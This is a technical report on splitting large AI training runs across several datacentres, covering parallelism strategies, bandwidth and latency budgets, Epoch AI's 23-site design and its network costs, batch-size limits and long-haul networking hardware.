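# Training one AI model across several datacentres: feasibility, coordination and security

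## How a training run is divided among chips

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips at once, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's equivalent, TPUs. These chips must exchange data constantly, so developers have usually put them all in one datacentre. Training across several datacentres uses chips at two or more sites in a single run to produce one model. A site here means one datacentre campus whose buildings share a fast local network.

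Scarce electricity is the main reason to split a training run across datacentres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* cites projections of 10-gigawatt training clusters by the end of the decade, but the best-placed American gas plant it surveyed had about 0.8 gigawatts to spare. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and power as the reason for linking two distant sites, and Shilov's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) describes the same pressure on clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

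A training run spread over several sites should be compared with the same run at a single site on the quality of the model and on the time, money and risk involved. Epoch AI calculates that its design for a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites would add at most 5% to the training time and less than 1% to the construction cost, but nobody has built such a network. The risks of breakdown and theft are harder to quantify.

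### One training step

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights in steps to improve these predictions. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic that training generates, divides each step into four phases.

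In the forward pass, a portion of text goes through the model's layers in order. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations, and the last layer produces the predictions. A single number, the loss, measures how far the predictions are from the tokens that actually came next. The backward pass then runs from the last layer to the first and computes, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Together, these values are called the gradient.

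The text that goes into one step is the batch. It rarely fits into a chip's memory, so the chip takes it in smaller portions, called mini-batches, and adds up their gradients, which is the third phase. Only then do the weights change. In the simplest version the rule is

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

where the learning rate is a small number that sets how far each step moves. Batches in large runs hold roughly one to ten million tokens. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, used about 3.2 million, which Avesani and colleagues equate to some 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy* per step.

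Training a large model takes too much memory and time for a single chip. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, counts 16 bytes of memory per weight during training: the weight itself, a more precise master copy, its gradient, and the running statistics that practical update rules keep. A model with 535 billion weights therefore needs almost 8 tebibytes. An NVIDIA B200 chip holds 185 gibibytes, so this data would fill more than forty of them before any text was processed. Avesani and colleagues roughly estimate that even a model with 1.3 billion weights would need more than three years on one chip to process a trillion tokens.

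### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The copies compute different gradients because they process different text, so they average their gradients before making the same update to their weights. If the shares are equal, this average is the gradient of the whole batch, apart from rounding, because the loss on a batch is itself an average over its tokens. Training is synchronous when the copies wait for one another and average their gradients at every step.

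The exchange that leaves every copy with the same averaged gradient is an all-reduce. Avesani and colleagues work through a small model of about 128 million weights on eight chips, where the gradient takes up 256 megabytes (MB). Each chip could simply send its gradient to the seven others, at a cost of 1,792 MB per chip. The common method for large gradients arranges the chips in a ring instead and cuts the gradient into eight pieces. Each chip passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After seven rounds every chip holds one finished piece, and seven more rounds carry the finished pieces to everyone. With *p* participants and a gradient of size *M*, each participant sends

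2 × (*p* − 1)/*p* × *M*

which is 448 MB in this case and stays below 2*M* however many chips join. For two participants it is exactly *M*. Two sites that average their gradients in this way each send one gradient's worth of data per step.

Even inside one cluster, the exchange takes time. Avesani and colleagues ran a small model on seven single-GPU machines joined by links of 10 gigabits per second (Gb/s), which is slow for a modern datacentre. Together, the seven chips did 4.7 times the work of one, and the all-reduce took up about a quarter of each step.

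Pipeline parallelism divides the model by depth. One chip holds the first few layers, the next chip holds the following few, and so on. Chips send activations to the next chip during the forward pass and the corresponding gradients to the previous chip during the backward pass. Later chips sit idle until the first activations reach them. Developers shorten these idle periods, known as bubbles, by splitting each mini-batch into microbatches that pass through the chips one after another.

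Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across several chips. Each chip does part of the same matrix multiplication, and the chips must combine their partial results before the next operation can begin. Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that picks one or a few of them for each token. Different chips hold different experts, so each token's activations travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts and then back.

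The table gives the traffic in the example by Avesani and colleagues. The figures for expert parallelism assume that each token goes to one expert and that tokens are spread evenly over eight chips.

| Kind | What each chip holds | What it sends | How often | Size of each exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The whole model | The gradient | Once per step | 256 MB |
| Pipeline | A run of consecutive layers | Activations forward, their gradients back | Once each way per mini-batch, at each boundary | 50 MB |
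| Tensor | A slice of every layer | Partial results, by all-reduce | Four times per layer per mini-batch | 50 MB |
| Expert | Some of the experts in each layer | Activations of individual tokens | Four times per expert layer per mini-batch | 44 MB |

In this small model, the sizes of the transfers are within a factor of six of one another, but their frequencies differ far more. Tensor parallelism requires an all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds (ms) in the forward pass and every 3 ms in the backward pass. The gradient grows with the number of weights, reaching about 800 gigabytes for a model with 400 billion weights, whereas activations grow with the amount of text and the width of the layers.

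Large runs combine several of these methods. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, contrasts two cases. Meta trained its 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, using tensor, pipeline, data and context parallelism, the last of which divides long texts among chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model without tensor parallelism, using pipeline parallelism and spreading the experts 64 ways instead.

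### Bandwidth and latency

Bandwidth is the amount of data that a link carries per second. Latency is the delay before a given bit arrives at the other end. Chen, Kubicek and colleagues (2025), in *CrossPipe*, a study of training across datacentres, use a standard model in which the two simply add up:

time for a message = latency + size ÷ bandwidth

Operators can increase bandwidth by paying for more fibres and faster equipment at each end. Spending does little to reduce latency over long distances, because light in ordinary glass fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre. A signal therefore takes about 5 ms to travel 1,000 km in each direction, whatever the link's bandwidth.

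If a site sends a one-gigabyte gradient over 1,000 km at 100 Gb/s, the data take 80 ms to get onto the fibre and 5 ms to travel, or 85 ms in total. With ten times the bandwidth the total falls to 13 ms, and with a hundred times to 5.8 ms. Any further increase would save less than 1 ms, because bandwidth does not affect the 5 ms travel time.

Tensor parallelism would be far too slow over such a distance. In the example above, one layer needs about 9 ms of computing per mini-batch, forward and backward together. Each of its four all-reduces would wait at least 5 ms for the light to arrive, so the chips would wait at least 20 ms for every 9 ms of work, however much bandwidth the link had. With data parallelism, the same eight chips compute for roughly 600 ms per step and then exchange data once, so the 5 ms delay adds less than 1% to the step. The remaining problem is bandwidth, which a company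 can buy more of.

### What crosses the boundary between sites

Developers therefore keep the most frequent exchanges on the shortest links. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) orders the types of parallelism from innermost to outermost as tensor, context, pipeline and data. Tensor parallelism usually stays within one server, and data parallelism goes outermost because it tolerates the most delay. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google divided its Gemini Ultra model among the chips inside each "superpod", a large block of TPUs, and used data parallelism between superpods in several datacentres. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes synchronous data parallelism over blocks of 8,960 chips, again in several datacentres. NVIDIA trained a model of 340 billion weights at two sites about 1,000 km apart and kept more than 96% of the throughput it had measured with a similar number of chips at one site.

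Data parallelism also places few requirements on the sites. Each can divide its copy of the model to suit its hardware, and in Epoch AI's design a larger site takes a larger share of the batch.

Chen and colleagues rule out tensor and expert parallelism between sites, but argue that pipeline parallelism generally beats data parallelism there because activations are smaller than gradients. By their measure, data parallelism sends about 24 times as much data as pipeline parallelism for Llama 3 405B, and about 182 times as much for DeepSeek-V3, which has a larger gradient because of its many experts. However, these ratios assume that each copy of the model processes only one sequence of text per step. Each additional sequence adds activations to send but does not enlarge the gradient. At ten million tokens per step, the same model sizes and layer widths give ratios of about 2.5 and 10, so pipeline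 parallelism still sends less data, but its advantage shrinks as batches grow.

Delays between sites also affect pipeline and data parallelism differently. Chen and colleagues find that under a common pipeline schedule, the chain of operations that determines how long a step takes can cross between sites many times, in proportion to the number of microbatches. They reorder the work so that chips have something to compute while data are in transit, which cut training time by up to 33.6% compared with conventional schedules under the same memory limits. *Many Processors, Still One Computer* (2026) ranks pipeline parallelism as the most latency-tolerant kind, the reverse of Meta's order. Both rankings are defensible, because data parallelism incurs the delay only once per step, but a pipeline with enough microbatches in flight can keep computing through repeated delays.

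The choice between pipeline and data parallelism across sites depends on the bandwidth of the link between them. *GeoPipe* (2025), which extends pipeline parallelism over three datacentres with 64 Huawei processors, assumes that dedicated high-bandwidth networks between sites are impractical and that training must share existing lines. Pipeline parallelism is the better fit when bandwidth is low, but the largest developers can pay for high-bandwidth links and usually choose data parallelism.

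### How far apart, and whose chips

"Multiple datacentres" can mean buildings next door to each other or sites an ocean apart. Four distances need separating.

Dividing a run among buildings on one campus is relatively easy. Chen and colleagues put the latency at no more than 10 microseconds, with 800 Gb/s for each network port, and treat the communication overhead as negligible. Such a run still counts as a run at one site. Gemini 2.5 may be an example, because Epoch AI suspects that the "multiple datacenters" used to train it were two to four neighbouring buildings, possibly all on one campus in New Albany, Ohio.

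Sites within about 100 km of each other have a latency of up to half a millisecond each way. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a commercial system that presents two datacentres 83 km apart as one cluster. WEKA, which supplies the system's storage, gives a round trip of 0.9 ms in *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026). Light takes 0.83 ms of that to travel through the fibre, so engineers can remove almost none of the delay.

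The delay across a continent is several milliseconds or more. Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World’s First AI Superfactory'*, so a signal takes at least 5.6 ms each way. Epoch AI's ring of 23 sites in the eastern United States is 4,800 km long, and light takes 24 ms to go round it.

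Between continents, 6,000 km of cable adds 30 ms of delay each way, and bandwidth is scarcer. The transatlantic cable MAREA carries 200 terabits per second in total, a thirtieth of what Epoch AI specifies for each link of its overland ring. Customers who rent ordinary cloud machines get far less. Chen and colleagues measured 1.4 to 5 Gb/s between distant cloud regions, with latencies of 30 to 100 ms.

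Who owns the chips matters as much as how far apart they are. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reserves "distributed" for runs in which one organisation coordinates distant pools of chips, and "decentralised" for runs in which a community contributes hardware with no central coordinator. Usage varies, and Epoch AI's title applies "decentralized" to company-run sites. Company-run training is the main subject here. A company can lay dedicated fibre between its sites, while volunteers must rely on the internet. Epoch AI calculates that a business connection of 10 Gb/s with 100 ms of latency can send the gradient of a model with 560 million weights in one second. Such a model is roughly a thousandth of the size of DeepSeek-V3. Volunteer projects therefore use low-communication training, in which participants work alone for many steps between exchanges. Companies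 can use the same methods when their own links have too little bandwidth.

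## Exchanging gradients at every step: the time budget

Splitting synchronous training across sites slows it only slightly when the sites spend much longer computing than exchanging gradients. A developer can estimate both times from a few known quantities before laying any fibre.

### Computing time and exchange time

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for every weight that the token uses. The forward pass needs two of them, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass needs four. In a mixture-of-experts model, the chosen experts and the shared parts of the network together make up these active weights. This gives

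computing time per step = 6 × active weights × tokens per batch ÷ (cluster throughput × utilisation)

Throughput is the number of operations per second that the chips could do at best, and utilisation is the share of it that they achieve in practice. Epoch AI puts utilisation in notable training runs between 17% and 55%. The exchange between sites follows the rule for any message:

exchange time = propagation delay + bits sent ÷ bandwidth

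The gradient contains one number, usually 16 bits long, for every weight in the model, whether active or not. If each link carries about one gradient per step and the propagation delay is small, dividing the second formula by the first gives

exchange time ÷ computing time ≈ 16/6 × (total weights ÷ active weights) × (throughput × utilisation) ÷ (tokens per batch × bandwidth)

The bandwidth required does not depend on the size of the model, because a model twice as large has twice as much gradient to send but also needs twice as much computing. Doubling the number of chips doubles the bandwidth required, since each step finishes in half the time. Doubling the batch size halves the bandwidth. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train across sites than dense ones, because each token uses only some of the weights but the sites must exchange gradients for all of them. A model with 18 times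 as many total weights as active ones needs 18 times the bandwidth of a dense model that does the same computing.

### What overlap can save

If the sites stop computing to exchange gradients, each step takes the computing time plus the exchange time. Sites can shorten the step by sending part of the gradient while they compute the rest. The last layer's gradient is ready first, so they can send it while the chips work on earlier layers.

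How much time this saves depends on how each site processes its share of the batch. If a site works through several microbatches and sums their gradients, the sums are complete only during the last microbatch's backward pass. Chen and colleagues therefore let each portion of the model start its exchange once that pass has gone through it. Backward passes account for about two-thirds of the computing, so a site with ten microbatches per step can overlap the exchange with only about a fifteenth of its computing time.

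Some delay remains even with perfect overlap, because the first layer's gradient is ready last and the next forward pass can't start without that layer's new weights. In strictly synchronous training, the chips must therefore wait at least one propagation delay per step.

### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design

Epoch AI worked out this budget for a hypothetical run with 10 gigawatts of power. The 23 sites on the 4,800 km ring would be beside gas power stations that each have roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Ten gigawatts would supply about 51,000 of NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. Together, the GPUs could perform at most 1.84 × 10²² operations per second, and Epoch AI assumes the run would achieve 30% of that.

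The model has 72 trillion weights, of which 4 trillion are active, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. Each step then takes

6 × (4 × 10¹²) × (1.1 × 10⁹) ÷ (1.84 × 10²² × 0.3) ≈ 4.8 seconds

and the whole run takes 1.8 million steps, or about 100 days. Epoch AI chose pre-training as a stress test. In practice much of the computing would probably go to reinforcement learning and to generating training data, which are easier to spread out.

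To combine the gradients, the sites run a two-way version of the ring all-reduce. They cut the gradient into 23 pieces and assign each piece to a different site. Partial sums of a piece travel to its assigned site from both sides of the ring, and the eleven sites on each side add their own values as the sums pass through. The assigned site then holds the complete sum and sends it back out in both directions. All 23 pieces move at once, so every link stays busy. Each link carries 22/23 of a gradient in each direction, half of what it would carry in a one-way ring, and the signals cover roughly the length of the ring once instead of twice.

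At 16 bits per weight, the gradient is 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 10¹⁵ bits). Epoch AI specifies 6 petabits per second (Pb/s) in each direction on every link, which moves the gradient in 192 milliseconds (ms). Light needs another 24 ms to go round the ring. The switches add about 28 microseconds per site, well under 1 ms in total, and resending corrupted packets adds about 1 ms. The exchange therefore takes roughly 220 ms, or 4.5% of the computing time, which is within Epoch AI's ceiling of 5%. This would add four and a half days to a 100-day run.

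That figure assumes no overlap between communication and computation. If the sites overlapped everything except the 24 ms of travel with computation, the added time would fall to 0.5%. They could do this if they split each batch into no more than about 16 mini-batches, because the final backward pass would then take longer than the 192 ms of sending.

The servers could send enough data to fill such links. Each rack has 28.8 terabits per second (Tb/s) of external network capacity, so the smallest site, with about 1,530 racks, could send 44 Pb/s. This capacity has to cover two links to neighbouring sites as well as traffic between the site's own buildings.

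### What the network would cost

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million. Burying fibre costs roughly $53,000 per kilometre. Each pair of fibres carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s), so each link needs about 120 pairs, which together add only $6,700 per kilometre. Over 4,800 km, the fibre and its burial come to $290 million. The other $120 million pays for 236 switches at each site, at about $21,600 each.

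This list omits the most expensive component. Every 800 Gb/s channel needs a coherent transceiver at each end, a module that converts electrical signals to and from light that can travel long distances. A 6 Pb/s link has 7,500 channels, so the 23 links need 345,000 transceivers. Cignal AI (2025), a market research firm, forecast shipments of more than 200,000 such modules in 2026 for over $1 billion, which implies about $5,000 each. At that price, the network's transceivers would cost about $1.7 billion, four times Epoch AI's total cost estimate. The network would also need more transceivers than Cignal AI forecast for the whole of 2026. But the market is growing quickly. Cignal AI (2026) expects sales of the longer-range type alone to rise from about $100 million in 2025 to nearly $1 billion in 2026.

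Epoch AI leaves out amplifiers, which restore the strength of the light along the way, and guesses that they would add $500 to $1,000 per kilometre, or at most $4.8 million. This looks much too low. Meta (2025) reports that operators usually space amplifier sites 80 to 100 km apart. The links in the ring average 209 km, so each needs two sites, or 46 in all. NTIA, the American telecommunications agency, lists equipment huts at $326,000 to $342,000 and backup generators at $70,000 to $182,000. The huts and generators alone would cost $18 to $24 million for the 46 sites.

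The amplifiers are harder to price. Each fibre needs one at each end and one at each hut, or about 22,000 for the ring. *SAT.STFR.FRQ (UWA) Detail Design Report (MID)* (2018), an engineering document for a radio telescope, lists a single unit at about $6,700. At that price the amplifiers would cost about $150 million, though a bulk buyer might pay much less. The signals would not need to be decoded and retransmitted between sites, since Bell Labs' *Infinite Capacity Engine* advertises 800 Gb/s transceivers with a reach of over 1,700 km.

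The 236 switches per site are also too few, because the two long-haul links would use every port and leave none to connect the site's own servers. Doubling the number of switches would add another $120 million.

| Item | Estimated cost | In Epoch AI's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Burying and buying fibre | $290 million | Yes |
| Switches for the long-haul links | $120 million | Yes |
| Switches facing the servers | $120 million | No |
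| Transceivers | $1,700 million | No |
| Amplifiers, huts and generators | $170 million | No |
| Total | $2,400 million | |

The fuller total is about six times the original. This raises the network's share of the $90 billion that Epoch AI allows for building the datacentres from less than 1% to 2.7%. Including the $150 billion for the racks, the share is 1%. Cost is therefore unlikely to rule out the design, since the network would stay below 2% of the combined $240 billion even if transceivers cost twice as much as assumed here.

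### How large a batch can be

The batch size is a much weaker point, because batches of 1.1 billion tokens are far larger than any that developers are known to have used. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3 trained with at most 63 million tokens per batch. With batches of that size, a step in the ten-gigawatt run would last only 270 ms. The exchange would still take 220 ms, because the gradient would be the same size, so without overlap the run would take 179 days instead of 100.

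Extra bandwidth would shorten the exchange only up to a point. If the smallest site devoted all its network capacity to its two links, each could carry 22 Pb/s, and the exchange would still take 76 ms, or 28% of the computing time.

Developers cannot simply choose a larger batch, because its benefits run out. The gradient of a batch is an estimate of the best direction in which to change the weights. More tokens make the estimate more precise, but beyond some point the added precision hardly improves the step. The critical batch size marks that point. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with a formula for the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss:

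tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

The minimum is the number that would suffice with very small batches. At the critical batch size a run needs twice as many tokens as that, and also twice the smallest possible number of steps. Bergsma and colleagues trained around 400 models and found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data:

critical batch size = 0.0471 × (minimum tokens)^0.462

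counted in sequences of 2,048 tokens. Putting in 2,000 trillion tokens gives 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the number in Epoch AI's design.

The 5% overhead therefore comes from comparing two runs that both use the critical batch size. Both need about twice as many tokens as a run with small batches, and a single-site run could more easily use smaller ones. A fairer comparison counts both the extra tokens and the time spent on exchanges. The table does this for three batch sizes, assuming that exchanges don't overlap with computation and that the critical batch size stays at 1.1 billion tokens. The last column compares each run with an ideal one that uses very small batches and loses no time to exchanges.

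| Tokens per batch | Computing per step | Time added by exchange | Extra tokens needed | Total time compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 million | 0.27 s | 79% | 6% | 1.9 times |
| 230 million | 1.0 s | 22% | 21% | 1.5 times |
| 1.1 billion | 4.8 s | 4.5% | 100% | 2.1 times |

By this measure the design would do better with a batch about a fifth as large. Total time is proportional to

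(1 + *B* ÷ *B*crit) × (1 + *b* ÷ *B*)

where *B* is the batch size, *B*crit is the critical batch size, and *b* is the batch whose computing takes exactly as long as the exchange, here about 50 million tokens. The product is smallest when *B* is the square root of *b* × *B*crit, or about 230 million tokens. The sites would then spend more of their time exchanging gradients, but would reach the same loss about 30% sooner. With overlap that hid all but the 24 ms of travel, the best batch would shrink to about 80 million tokens, and total time to about 1.15 times the ideal.

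A real single-site run would also fall short of the ideal. A batch of 63 million tokens spread over 51,000 racks gives each rack only about 1,200 tokens per step, which is too few to easily keep its 72 GPUs busy. A cluster of this size would need large batches even on one campus, so distance causes only part of the loss.

All these figures rest on a long extrapolation. Bergsma and colleagues trained models with up to 3.3 billion weights on up to 549 billion tokens. The ten-gigawatt run would use about 3,600 times that much data. Over that range, raising the exponent by 0.05 would raise the predicted batch size by about half.

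Other work gives the trend some independent support. Bergsma and colleagues compare their law with one from Hanlin Zhang and others, who trained differently and found an exponent of 0.47. Converted to the same definition, that law extrapolates to about 1.8 billion tokens. The formula also fits an older experiment with the language model BERT. It predicts a critical batch of about 12 million tokens, and the experimenters saw no further speed-up when they doubled the batch to 16.8 million. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise finds that the effect of batch size depends strongly on the number of training tokens and hardly at all on model size.

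*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) challenges the theory behind the formula. Many developers now raise the learning rate briefly at the start, hold it constant for most of the run and lower it at the end. During the constant phase, larger batches need more tokens than smaller ones to reach higher losses, as the theory predicts, but fewer to reach lower losses. The most efficient batch size also grows as training proceeds. This would favour training across sites, because large batches late in a run would waste less data than the formula implies. However, the models tested had at most one billion weights, and the largest batches had 7.5 million tokens, about 1/150 of the batch size Epoch AI assumes.

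The result also depends on the amount of data. Epoch AI assumes 500 training tokens per active weight, while about 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing. Developers often use more than 20 because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. If the same cluster trained a model at 20 tokens per active weight, with the same proportion of experts, the model would have 20 trillion active weights and use 400 trillion training tokens. Its critical batch would be about half as large, and the exchange would add about 8% instead of 4.5%.

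If the true critical batch size were only 300 million tokens, a run that didn't overlap gradient exchange with computing would take about twice the ideal time, even at the best batch size. Synchronous training at this scale would then depend on doing most of the exchange while computing continues.

### Splitting the layers between sites

When pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers between sites, all copies of a given layer are on the same campus and exchange weight gradients only there. Only activations and their gradients cross the long-distance link, and they travel in opposite directions, so they do not compete for bandwidth.

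Palak, Reddy and colleagues at Microsoft Research argue in *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training* (2024) that this arrangement becomes more attractive as models grow. The activations sent for each token grow in proportion to layer width, but most of the computing grows with the square of the width, so the chips have more computing to do during each transfer when the model is wider.

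In an initial test of existing software, six GPUs at three sites, with an artificial delay of 40 ms between sites, took more than 15 times as long per step with data parallelism as at a single site. Pipeline parallelism slowed down less, but communication still took up about 90% of each step. Besides the usual wait for the first activations, GPUs sat idle between microbatches because sending the activations took longer than computing them. GPUs holding earlier layers also finished their forward passes and then waited for gradients to come back.

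Much of the trouble came from a default setting in PyTorch, the standard training software, which opened only one connection between each pair of machines. The speed of a single connection falls with distance, from 1,220 megabits per second at 10 ms of delay to 293 at 40 ms. Palak and colleagues built Atlas, which opens many connections at once and reaches 5,000 megabits per second at any distance. That speed appears to be the cloud provider's limit for each machine.

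Atlas also makes parallel pipelines take turns on the link. Suppose computing a microbatch takes 10 ms and sending its activations takes 30 ms. With three pipelines, each machine normally sends its own data at 5 Gb/s, and the next site waits 30 ms. In Atlas, the machine whose turn it is splits its data with the other two over the fast local network, and all three send their shares at the same time, which takes 10 ms. Activations then arrive as fast as the next site can process them, which removes the gaps between microbatches.

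On 12 GPUs, Atlas trained up to 17 times faster than existing systems, but most of that gain came from the extra connections. When Palak and colleagues gave the other systems multiple connections too, Atlas was at best 1.5 to 1.8 times faster. Its GPUs were still busy only about 45% of the time. A companion system, BubbleTea, raised this to as much as 94% by using the idle periods to process prompts for other, already trained models. This uses the chips more fully but does not speed up training.

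In simulations with five sites of 600 GPUs each, Atlas delivered 4.3 to 4.7 times the training speed of one site. But adding only 60 GPUs at a second site to 600 at the first lengthened each step by about 11%, which cancelled out the extra computing power.

These experiments used rented cloud machines with slow connections, where pipelines have the greatest advantage. Chen and colleagues simulated training Llama 3 405B across two sites. Pipeline parallelism was up to three times as fast as data parallelism at 32 Gb/s, but the advantage had disappeared by about 8 Tb/s. Delays between 4 and 128 ms hardly mattered, since the forward pass alone took about 109 ms per microbatch at each stage. In separate tests, more memory and larger batches could hide a long delay almost completely but could only partly make up for a lack of bandwidth. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling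 in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) reports that severe bottlenecks on the links can make training up to 24 times slower than inside one cluster.

A pipeline would need far less bandwidth than data parallelism in Epoch AI's design too. Scaling up the layers of Llama 3 405B to 4 trillion active weights suggests a width of about 35,000 numbers. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, each boundary between sites would then carry about 0.6 petabits of activations per step. That is roughly half the size of the gradient and, more importantly, the sites could spread it over the whole 4.8 seconds. A link of about 130 Tb/s would be enough, which is less than a fortieth of what Epoch AI specifies. The cost of transceivers would fall from $1.7 billion to about $40 million.

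In return, the sites would depend on one another throughout each step. The last of 23 sites would have no work until the first microbatch had passed through the other 22. With equal stages and a simple schedule, the developer would need at least 440 microbatches per step to keep this idle time to 5%. The sites also differ in size by more than a factor of two, so the developer would have to give larger sites more layers.

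## Long-haul links and the sites already joined

The time budget for a training step is calculated as if a link carries data at its full bandwidth throughout each exchange, but real links often carry less. Each part of the path has its own limit, and the rules that training chips follow to share a network were designed for distances of a few hundred metres.

### The path from chip to chip

NVIDIA's software for training across datacentres uses a method called hierarchical all-reduce. With two sites, the chips at each site first add up their gradients so that each chip holds the site's total for one small piece of the gradient. Each chip then swaps its total with the chip that holds the same piece at the other site, and both add the two totals together. Finally, the chips at each site share the finished pieces among themselves. Only the swap uses the long-haul link, so each site sends just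 one gradient's worth of data, however many chips it has.

For the swap, a network card reads the piece from the chip's memory and cuts it into packets of a few kilobytes. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) gives speeds of up to 400 Gb/s per GPU for these connections, and Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives 800 Gb/s for the company's newer sites. A single 800 Gb/s card would take eight seconds to send the 800-gigabyte gradient of a model with 400 billion weights. A thousand cards working in parallel would take 8 ms, but only if the rest of the path could carry 800 Tb/s, so the cards are rarely the bottleneck.

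The packets next pass through switches, which combine traffic from many cards and send it to the ports that lead off the site. Meta's newest switches, which Sunkad and Baldonado describe in *OCP Summit 2026* (2026), have 128 ports of 800 Gb/s each. At each end, a 1 Pb/s link would need 1,250 of these ports leading off the site and another 1,250 facing the servers, or about 20 switches.

Transceivers in the ports then send the data as light. The cheap ones used inside buildings vary only the light's brightness. They use four brightness levels, so each pulse, or symbol, carries two bits, and an 800 Gb/s connection often needs eight pairs of fibres. Coherent transceivers vary both brightness and phase, separately in each of two polarisations. Patel and colleagues count 16 possible states per polarisation, which makes 256 combinations, or eight bits per symbol. An 800 Gb/s channel then fits on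 one wavelength.

Packing in more bits puts the states closer together, so it takes less noise to confuse one with another. Coherent transceivers therefore trade speed against reach. The models that plug straight into a switch covered 120 to 500 km when Patel and colleagues wrote. Longer routes needed larger, more expensive units called transponders, although newer pluggable models go further.

A multiplexer then combines many wavelengths on one pair of fibres. Patel and colleagues describe a system with 152 wavelengths, which at 800 Gb/s each would carry 121.6 Tb/s. Operators typically aim for 20 to 60 Tb/s. They often begin with a few wavelengths and add more as demand grows, so they can raise a route's capacity many times over without digging new trenches.

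The amplifiers along the route boost the light without converting it to electricity, but each one adds noise. After every third amplifier, another device corrects the differences that have built up between wavelengths. On routes of several thousand kilometres, so much noise can accumulate that the operator has to convert the signal to electricity, clean it up and send it out again through a second set of transponders.

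At the far end the same equipment works in reverse, and a network card writes the piece into the memory of the receiving chip.

A developer can overcome most of these limits by spending more money. Patel and colleagues argue that 1,000 fibre pairs between Phoenix and Dallas would cost only slightly more than 200, because trenches cost far more than the fibre in them. But permits and construction take time, so in the short term a developer has to use the fibre already in the ground. Submarine cables are harder to expand, because they usually hold only 8 to 12 pairs.

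### Why distance disturbs the network

Training clusters usually move data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards write directly into another machine's memory without involving its processor. RDMA is fast, but its common forms work well only if the network loses almost no packets. The methods for preventing and repairing losses depend on quick feedback from the receiver.

Over 1,000 km of fibre, feedback takes at least 10 ms, 5 ms each way. In that time an 800 Gb/s sender transmits

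800 Gb/s × 10 ms = 8 gigabits, or 1 gigabyte

On a long-haul link, half of the data a sender transmits before it gets a reply is inside the fibre at any moment. Within a building, where a round trip might take 10 microseconds, the same sender transmits only one megabyte before it gets a reply, a thousandth of the long-haul amount.

The delay on a long link affects buffers first. A switch whose memory is filling up can send a pause signal to the device before it on the path. Over a long link, the signal takes 5 ms to arrive, and the device keeps sending until then. The switch therefore needs about a gigabyte of free memory per 800 Gb/s port to hold the incoming data, or it must drop packets.

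The same delay affects congestion control. Switches mark packets when a queue starts to build, the receiver reports the marks, and the sender slows down. If exchanging a gradient takes 100 ms, this feedback loop can run 10,000 times in that period within a building, but only ten times over 1,000 km. Over the longer distance, a sender can overfill a queue long before the first report arrives, and then leave the link underused after the queue has cleared.

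Lost packets are the most expensive problem. Some RDMA equipment accepts packets only in order, so the sender must go back to the missing packet and resend everything after it. Suppose packets hold 4 kilobytes and the network loses one in a million. About 250,000 packets are in flight over 1,000 km, so each loss forces the sender to repeat a gigabyte, and useful throughput falls to

1 ÷ (1 + 250,000 ÷ 1,000,000) = 80%

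of the link's bandwidth. Within a building, the same loss rate would cost 0.025%. Selective retransmission, in which the sender repeats only the missing packets, removes nearly all of this waste. It still can't deliver a lost packet sooner than one round trip later, and in synchronous training the whole run waits for the last packet.

Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering*, study the congestion that occurs when gradients arriving from another site compete with local traffic for the same ports at the destination. Congestion signals reach the distant senders several milliseconds too late, so many packets are lost. Their remedy, Spillway, stores the packets that a switch would otherwise drop in spare memory elsewhere in the destination datacentre and releases them when the congestion has passed. In large simulations,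 this shortened training steps by up to 14% without changes to the servers or the training software. They also built a hardware prototype.

Another approach, *MatchRDMA* (2026), shortens the feedback loop by dividing the long-haul connection into segments and matching the rates at which they send. Equipment near the sender can then respond without waiting for a signal from the far end, though it has to hold or resend data if something goes wrong further along.

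### Equipment sold for links between sites

Network suppliers began to market products for this purpose in 2025 under the name "scale-across", and they differ in where they tackle the delay.

NVIDIA's Spectrum-XGS mostly changes the network's algorithms. According to *Connecting Distributed Data Centers into Large AI Factories with Scale-Across Networking* (2025), it adapts congestion control and routing for links longer than 500 metres, using the network's measurements of its own traffic. Two buildings on the same campus can be that far apart, so a buyer of Spectrum-XGS isn't necessarily joining distant sites.

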